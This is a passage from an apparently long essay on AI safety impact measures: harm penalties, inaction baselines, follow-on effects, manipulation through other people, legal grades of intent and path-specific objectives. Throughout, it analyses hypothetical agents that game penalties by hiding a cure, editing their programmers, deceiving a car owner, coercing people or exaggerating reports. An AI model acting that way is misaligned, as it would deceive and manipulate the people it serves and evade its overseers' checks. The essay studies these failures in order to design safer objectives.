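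The interventionist definition has a different weakness. It treats drug 1 and drug 2 as equally good. Sawant and Stensrud could defend this on the grounds that a patient with no test results has an 80% chance of survival with either drug, so has no reason to prefer one. That seems right from the patient's point of view if survival is all that matters. An argument for a positive λ therefore needs another reason, such as the view that a doctor is more responsible for a death from the drug than for one from the disease.

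### Learning from past decisions

In practice, a designer may want an agent to learn from records of past decisions, and then has to make an assumption that those records can't confirm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption explicit. They subtract from each outcome β times the harm rate, which is the probability, for a person in state x, that action a gives a worse outcome than a reference action a′. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

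Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a, r′ and σ′ are the same for a′, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. We can estimate these four quantities from the records if no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and their results, but even then we can't estimate ρ, the correlation between the same person's outcomes under the two actions. Suppose a is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and close to zero if ρ is close to 1.

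Li and colleagues first estimate the harm rate for each recorded decision and subtract the penalty from its outcome. They then train an agent on the adjusted outcomes with fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates its estimates of each action's long-term value. In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 decisions each, the resulting policy did less harm than a policy trained the same way without the penalty, a random policy and the policy that generated the data. Its average outcome was the second best, behind the policy trained without the penalty.

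They also applied it to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly measurements each and tried penalties of 3, 5 and 7 with ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Learned with a harm penalty | 4.90 to 5.70 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Random | 3.36 | 0.339 |
| Treatments in the data | 3.35 | 0.383 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their policies are much safer without compromising effectiveness. Harm fell substantially, but the average outcome also fell by 6% to 19%. The results are less informative about the effect of ρ than they could be, because the policy without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at every value of ρ, even though the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ.

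The harm rate also gives a slight loss the same weight as a severe one, as in the tuberculosis example. Li and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the expected size of the loss, which would be better when some harms are much worse than others.

### Calculating the penalty before treatment

An agent needs to know the penalty before it chooses a drug, when nobody knows yet who is allergic. A designer could base the penalty on the lower bound on harm, the upper bound, or an estimate from a causal model. The table gives the result for each drug and for one coast in the hurricane example, where the risk is 10% with or without cooling.

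| Penalty based on | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | One coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The lower bound, max(0, p₀ − p₁), is the same as the person-by-person penalty from the hurricane case. It needs only trial data, but it misses the patients whom drug 2 kills. The upper bound is cautious, but it can't distinguish the drugs either, and it penalises almost any act with unpredictable effects. The causal model distinguishes them, but it also penalises the agent for ordinary cooling, because Richens and colleagues' definition counts every coast that a hurricane hits only because the agent acted.

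A reasonable compromise is to use the lower bound in general and the model's estimate only where there is separate evidence of how the act does harm, such as post-mortem examinations that find allergic reactions. The agent would then incur a penalty for drug 2 but not for cooling the data centre. The designer would still have to assume how many of the dead would have recovered untreated, because post-mortems cannot establish that.

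As with the default utility, someone other than the agent should set this assumption in advance and check how much the agent's choices change under other assumptions.

The agent can also gather better information before it acts. Suppose only drug 2 is available, but there is a test for the allergy. If the agent treats only the patients who are not allergic, all of them survive, and so do half of the allergic patients. The survival rate rises from 80% to 90%, and the expected harm falls to zero. With λ at 1, the expected value of V for a harm-averse agent rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which is twice the gain for an agent that considers only survival.

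## The pink car and the cured patients: effects that pass through other people

The agent in the drug examples treated its patients directly. An agent that only discovers a cure needs a journal to print the result, doctors to prescribe the drug and patients to accept it. Arbital has a simpler example, in which an AI paints cars pink and the owners notice. Suppose one of them then tells everyone. In both cases, people's reactions depend on the agent's work, and that work is also an actual cause of them. Counterfactual and causal definitions therefore both count these reactions as the agent's effects, although some of them are the reason people gave it the task.

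### The reward for hiding a success

Suppose 1,000 patients will die without a cure. An agent earns 100 points for finding a cure and loses 0.05 points for each patient whose fate differs from the initial inaction baseline.

| Course of action | Reward | Patients whose fate differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the cure and publish it | 100 | 1,000 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
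| Find the cure and hide it | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Hiding the cure scores higher than publishing it for any positive weight on the penalty. Penalising only losses doesn't reliably help, because a cure also causes losses, such as lower hospital incomes, which the agent can prevent by hiding it. The painter has a similar reason to stop the owner from noticing the new colour. In a more extreme version from Arbital, the AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

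Armstrong and Levinstein worried that news of an AI's success could have a large impact even if the task was modest. People would report and comment on it, and it might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If so, there may be no penalty weight at which the AI does something useful and still has a low impact.

The stepwise inaction baseline gives different results for the two examples. Once the car is pink, this baseline includes the owner noticing it, so a trick that stops the owner from noticing would incur a penalty. But an agent that has found a cure and told nobody can match the baseline by staying silent, because doing nothing at that point means not sharing the cure. If it publishes, it incurs a penalty for every patient it saves.

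Any inaction baseline also requires predicting how people would respond if the agent did nothing. If the painter did nothing, the owner might have a garage paint the car pink anyway. Painting the car would then have almost no measured impact, while hiding the colour would have a large one. The agent's reason to be honest would depend on whether the owner could get the car painted elsewhere.

### Effects downstream of the goal

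*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a robot that builds a house and then keeps its operator out, because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy. The paper suggests using causal counterfactuals to identify "follow-on effects", which are causally downstream of achieving the goal. The agent would look for a policy that has these effects and few others. Someone living in the house is a follow-on effect, but destroying nearby houses for materials isn't.

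Their definition is only a rough one, but an intervention in a structural causal model can make it precise. Let A be 1 if the agent does its research and G be 1 if a cure exists. L is the number of patients who live, and B is 1 if the research overloads the power grid and causes a blackout. If the agent doesn't hide the cure, the equations are

G = A
L = 1000 × G
B = A

An ordinary inaction baseline sets A to 0, which makes G, L and B all 0. The new baseline sets A to 0 but G to 1, as if the cure had appeared from nowhere, so L is 1,000 and B is 0. An agent that publishes the cure differs from this baseline only in causing the blackout, so it incurs a penalty only for that. An agent that hides the cure differs from it by 1,000 lives.

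Lindner and colleagues' later proposal, which forbids the agent to undo the consequences of its goal, relies on the same distinction and has the same weakness. Suppose the agent finds two cures. One is a pill that needs another month of work. The other is a live virus that is ready now but spreads from the patients to healthy people and kills 50 of them. If G stands for whichever cure the agent has found, the 50 deaths are consequences of the goal, so they are part of the baseline and incur no penalty. The agent therefore releases the virus if it gains anything by finishing early. Under the same rule, there would also be no penalty for Arbital's hypothetical cure that keeps replicating until it consumes the biosphere.

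Taylor and colleagues accept that follow-on effects and intended effects don't match perfectly. A badly designed house may collapse years later, which is an unintended follow-on effect, and spending money on materials is acceptable even though it isn't downstream of the finished house. They suggest that the agent ask its operator about possible effects of both kinds. Arbital adds that an impact measure could sort effects by size so that operators hear about all the large ones, but warns that an AI might influence the operators' answers.

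Arbital considers a more abstract way to separate the two kinds of consequence. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, and only a few use paint that replicates. We could therefore let G stand for an ordinary cure. If one ordinary cure in 100 killed 50 people, the baseline would include an average of half a death, and the virus would be penalized for the other 49.5. The article's counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, which should prevent any release of radioactivity rather than aim for the typical amount. If the measure counted only losses, it would no longer give the AI a reason to leak up to that amount, but it still wouldn't penalize a leak of typical size.

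Armstrong and Levinstein propose a related method that uses conditional probabilities. In their example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares the world with and without the AI only in cases where this announcement occurs. The AI can then make its owners rich without a penalty, provided that the rest of the world looks as it would have if a random choice had made them rich. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a desirable event that could have happened anyway.

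The same method can be applied with 1,000 drug compounds in place of the stocks. Ten compounds cure the disease, and one of those ten also poisons the patients years later. The announcement is that the patients have recovered. Among the cases where the random selector succeeds, 10% end in poisoning. If we measure only the change in the probability of poisoning, choosing the toxic cure has an impact of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and choosing a safe one has an impact of 0.1, so the AI prefers a safe one. But if nine of the ten cures were toxic, the impacts would swap and the AI would prefer a toxic one. Like the comparison with an ordinary cure, this method works only if most ways of succeeding are safe.

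### Policing people or using them

An exemption for follow-on effects doesn't cover an agent's influence on what people do before it reaches its goal. Alex Turner calls an agent "clingy" if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. Such an agent might prevent someone from lighting a forest fire because a remark it once made contributed to that person's decision.

Turner models the problem as a stochastic game between a human H and a machine M, in which the actions of both affect how the state changes. Their policies are π_H and π_M, and either can always do nothing, written ∅. The function effects(π_H, π_M) gives the set of all side effects, including delayed ones, that the two policies produce together. Turner assumes that M can identify every agent and predict all consequences perfectly. The aim is to find which of these effects M is responsible for.

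If each of them acts only once, M is responsible for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅),

which are the effects that wouldn't have occurred if M had done nothing. If they act repeatedly, H may change course after seeing what M does. Turner first considers a game in which earlier acts never affect which later acts are possible or what they do. There, the comparison lets H act as if it had seen M carry out its plan, while M in fact does nothing. H's reaction then occurs in both worlds and cancels out.

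In a more realistic game, M pushes a vase to the left and H decides to break it, which H can do only because M has moved it. The comparison above fails here because H's attempt can't break the vase if M does nothing, so M incurs the penalty for H's decision.

In Turner's solution, M runs two simulations at each turn, one in which it stops after that turn and one in which it stops a turn earlier. It lists the effects that appear only in the first simulation, and keeps those that also occur at the same moment in the actual outcome. Without this last step, M would be penalised for breaking a vase that it pushed off a table and then caught, because the vase breaks in the simulation where M stops after the push. To avoid penalising M for H's decision in the other example, the simulations must also leave out H's reaction to M's latest move.

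But leaving out people's reactions lets M cause harm through other people. If M forces H at gunpoint to break the vase, H still does the breaking, so the damage isn't counted as M's effect. Turner concludes that there is a trade-off, because an agent that does count people's reactions among its own effects has a reason to restrict what they do. Turner also doubts that anyone can distinguish coercion from an ordinary decision without making value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

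In the comments, Krakovna agreed that the turn-by-turn version gives the agent a reason to manipulate people, but questioned the other half of the trade-off. Krakovna suggested that a penalty that includes people's reactions might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence, because preventing people from acting is a large effect. Krakovna thought the choice might be between preventing offsetting, which the stepwise comparison does better, and preventing manipulation, which the initial inaction baseline does better. Turner replied that it was hard to see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset.

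An asteroid example from the same discussion supports Turner's reply. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards is a difference from the inactive world. The agent could therefore reduce its measured impact by stopping them from doing anything. The measure would not count this restriction as a large effect, because it compares the result with a world where people are dead rather than one where they are free.

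Krakovna also objected that the turn-by-turn comparison could miss delayed effects. Turner answered that each simulation continues past that turn, as an inaction rollout does. That doesn't help when the delayed effect depends on a person's reaction that the simulation leaves out.

A causal definition doesn't resolve the trade-off, because Halpern's conditions don't distinguish a decision made under threat from one made freely. The threat is an actual cause of the broken vase, and publishing a cure is also an actual cause of the prescriptions doctors write.

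### A breakfast that swings an election

Manipulation is easier to recognise when an agent threatens someone than when it only makes breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count making breakfast as a high impact, even if it changes the result of an election.

Under Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the AI's choice of food has no impact only if the AI can't predict how it will affect the vote. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning whichever food the AI serves, the choice has no impact. If the AI knows that apricots lead to a vote for Alice and biscuits to a vote for Bob, serving apricots instead of biscuits raises Alice's probability of winning from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this dependence on prediction as useful because it helps to separate small, inadvertent impacts from larger, deliberate ones.

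Prediction is different from deliberate influence, though. Filan imagines that the voter prefers biscuits, a normal breakfast, and that the AI knows how the vote will go. Armstrong and Levinstein would have it serve the biscuits. Filan is less sure, because an agent allowed to decide many close calls could have a lot of influence over important features of the world.

Suppose the agent makes breakfast for 1,000 such voters. If it gives each voter their favorite food, and their tastes are unrelated to how the food affects their votes, about 500 (usually between 470 and 530) vote for Alice. If it chooses each breakfast to help Alice, all 1,000 vote for her. The breakfasts are equally ordinary in both cases, and each vote depends on breakfast to the same extent. The results differ because in the second case the agent chose the food for its effect on the vote.

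A large but ordinary influence should therefore count for little if the agent would have made the same choice without it. This test depends on the agent's reasons, which are not part of the but-for test or Halpern's definition.

### No side effects without a purpose

In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), Hal Ashton argues that AI researchers have used the term "side effect" too loosely. If they don't agree on what it means, a method that prevents side effects in one sense may not prevent them in another. Calling a harm a side effect also makes it sound less culpable. Ashton starts from the medical definition of a side effect, a reaction secondary to a treatment's intended effect. An algorithm therefore has no side effects until we know its purpose and have mapped the relevant causal mechanisms.

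Ashton's procedure uses a causal graph. We first identify the outcomes that the policy is meant to achieve, then every intermediate outcome necessary for them. These intermediate outcomes also count as intended. Ashton calls this the "omelette requirement", since nobody can intend to make an omelette without intending to break eggs. Everything else that causally depends on the policy is a side effect.

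Suppose the research agent's purpose is for patients to recover. Doctors have to use the cure for that to happen, so their use of it is intended, not a side effect. The fall in hospital income is a side effect, though an acceptable one. The 50 deaths from the virus are also a side effect, because the patients could recover without them. Ashton's procedure therefore identifies the harm that the exemption for follow-on effects would excuse.

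The result changes if we use the agent's own objective instead of its owners' purpose. If the painter's objective is only to make the car pink, the owner's pleasure is a side effect, and an impact penalty would discourage it. But if the purpose is for the owner to enjoy a pink car, the owner noticing the colour is a necessary step towards it.

An outcome can be necessary for the agent's plan without being necessary for its task. Suppose the agent tests its cure by infecting healthy people without their consent. The infections are necessary for this plan, so they are intended and not a side effect of it. But if the agent could have used volunteers, the task didn't require them. A penalty that covered only side effects of the plan would leave out the harms that the agent used as a means. The designer should therefore penalise any harm that the task doesn't require, whether it is a means or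 a by-product.

The law grades harms by the mental state of whoever caused them. Ashton takes four grades from the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code in the United States. They apply as follows to deaths a cure might cause.

| Grade | The agent's state of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It aims at the outcome | It kills the patients to restore the expected death rate |
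| Knowledge | It knows the outcome is almost certain | It releases the virus, knowing that healthy people will die |
| Recklessness | It foresees the outcome as possible and goes ahead | It releases the virus after tests suggest that it might spread |
| Negligence | It doesn't foresee the outcome, but a reasonable person would | It never considers whether a live virus could spread |

An earlier paper by Ashton (2021) shows why the second grade is needed. In its example, the owner of a plane bombs it for the insurance money, killing everyone on board. Ashton finds that two counterfactual accounts of intention don't imply that the owner directly intended the deaths, since the owner would have collected the money even if everyone had survived. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and Ashton extends both accounts to include it. The research agent stands in the same relation to the people the virus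 kills.

These grades could help a designer decide how heavily to penalise a harm. But if the penalty depended only on what the agent knew, an agent could reduce it by not testing its cure, since it would then know less about the deaths it might cause. The grade of negligence is therefore important, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

### What the agent has a reason to control

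A designer who wants to use intention in this way needs a definition that applies to software. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable W if its influence on W helps it gain utility. To test for this, we give W the value it would have had under another decision, leave everything else as it is, and see whether the expected utility changes. The incentive can exist only if the graph has a path from the decision through W to a utility.

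Carey also defines an *impact incentive*, which covers side effects as well. There is an incentive to impact W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π gives

δ(W^π, W^π′) > c

in some circumstances. Here W^π and W^π′ are the values of W under the two policies, δ is a measure of distance and c is a threshold. W has to be downstream of the decision, and so does some utility, but W need not lie on the path between them.

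The pink car shows the difference. Suppose the painter earns its reward for the colour of the car, and the colour also determines what the owner believes:

decision → colour → reward
colour → owner's belief

Every optimal policy changes the owner's belief, so there is an impact incentive. There is no control incentive over the belief, because no arrow runs from it to the reward. If the designer penalises any change in the owner's belief, the penalty adds an arrow from the belief to the agent's total utility. This gives the agent a motive to deceive the owner, because it gains by painting the car while making the owner think it is still the old colour. More generally, Carey argues that if a policy changes a variable and the designer adds an impact measure for it, the agent will try to control that variable to keep it close to the baseline.

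Carey's thesis defines intention separately, building on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends to influence W if some otherwise worse policy would have been at least as good as the chosen one had W been guaranteed to turn out as it did. A plane's owner who bombs it for the insurance money intends to destroy it, because the owner would have no reason to plant the bomb if the plane's destruction were guaranteed. The owner doesn't directly intend the passengers' deaths, because guaranteeing only those deaths would not bring in the insurance money.

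These results depend on how we model the agent. Carey gives the example of a learning program that chooses actions by estimating their future reward. If we treat the whole program as an agent that seeks reward, it has a control incentive over the future state of its environment. But if we define the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, its effect on that state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases and can do the same harm.

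### Ignoring what other people can be made to do

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's motive for manipulation instead of penalising its effects. They divide the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part. A delicate variable is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political views are an example, because there may be no ethical way to rank them.

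The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through the delicate part, which makes its objective path-specific. For each action a, it calculates

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the value that the delicate variables Z would have had under a default action ā. The real Z may change, but the agent gains nothing by changing it.

The first test is a small world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one.

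To see how random mistakes affect the result, Farquhar and colleagues also gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. With a hidden penalty of 11 points for barging, it scored 0.9 on average, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. They consider it an advantage that the agent can adapt after an accident. But it also has no reason to help the person out of the river, because that would mean changing a variable it ignores, whereas an impact penalty could have given it a reason to help.

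In the cure example, the designer could treat doctors' trust as delicate, but not whether doctors have the formula. Suppose the agent earns a point for each patient treated. An honest report persuades doctors to treat 600 patients, and an exaggerated one persuades them to treat 900.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Trust held as after an honest report | Trust held as after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
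| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish honestly | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Publish and exaggerate | 900 | 600 | 0 |

If the default is an honest report, the agent has a reason to publish and none to exaggerate. An inaction baseline would be a poor choice here too, because it would make silence the default. The agent would then assume that doctors will never trust the cure, so it would have no reason to publish.

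Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an agent's motive to influence delicate variables makes it safe only if those variables are also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Users' preferences were not stable in their second experiment, which simulated recommendation systems choosing articles for ten types of user who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating the preferences as delicate slowed their change, with comparable accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The preferences still drifted, however, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. A system that predicts well shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the system gains by it.

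Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is that an agent will deliberately manipulate people, because these objectives leave users free to discover new interests. An impact measure is more suitable if the designer wants to prevent a change from any source, such as when a recommender should stop political extremists from winning over its users. Both methods require estimating what people would have thought in a different world. Carey notes that, for an impact measure, experiments can avoid this difficulty by comparing the distribution of opinions under two policies instead of comparing each person with their counterfactual self.

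### Whose intention draws the line

Suppose the research agent's reward is the number of patients who recover. The table applies each test to four results of its work.

| Result | Depends on the agent | The agent is an actual cause | The agent directly intends it | Its owners wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors use the cure and patients recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals lose income | Yes | Yes | No | They accept it |
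| A doctor tests the cure on unwilling patients because the agent threatened them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The virus kills 50 healthy people | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Dependence and causation are each the same in every row, so neither can separate the good results from the bad. The agent's intention varies, but it doesn't match what the owners wanted. Only the purpose of the people who set the task distinguishes good results from bad, as Ashton argues, and a causal graph helps by showing which steps that purpose requires.

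The agent's intention is useful more narrowly, for distinguishing manipulation from ordinary influence. If the agent can't gain anything through other people's decisions, it has no reason to restrict those people or make them do harm on its behalf. A path-specific objective can thus avoid both sides of Turner's trade-off, at least where the designer can specify which decisions to ignore and what the default should be. It doesn't protect the 50 people whom the virus kills, because the agent never aimed at their deaths. Protecting them requires a penalty for foreseeable losses that measures what depends on the agent.

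The two methods can conflict, because a penalty on a variable gives the agent a reason to control it. The designer should therefore penalise deaths and blackouts, but not changes in what people believe. Even a penalty on deaths could lead the agent to frighten patients away from a risky cure instead of making the cure safer. To prevent this, the penalty should also hold patients' trust at the level an honest report would produce.
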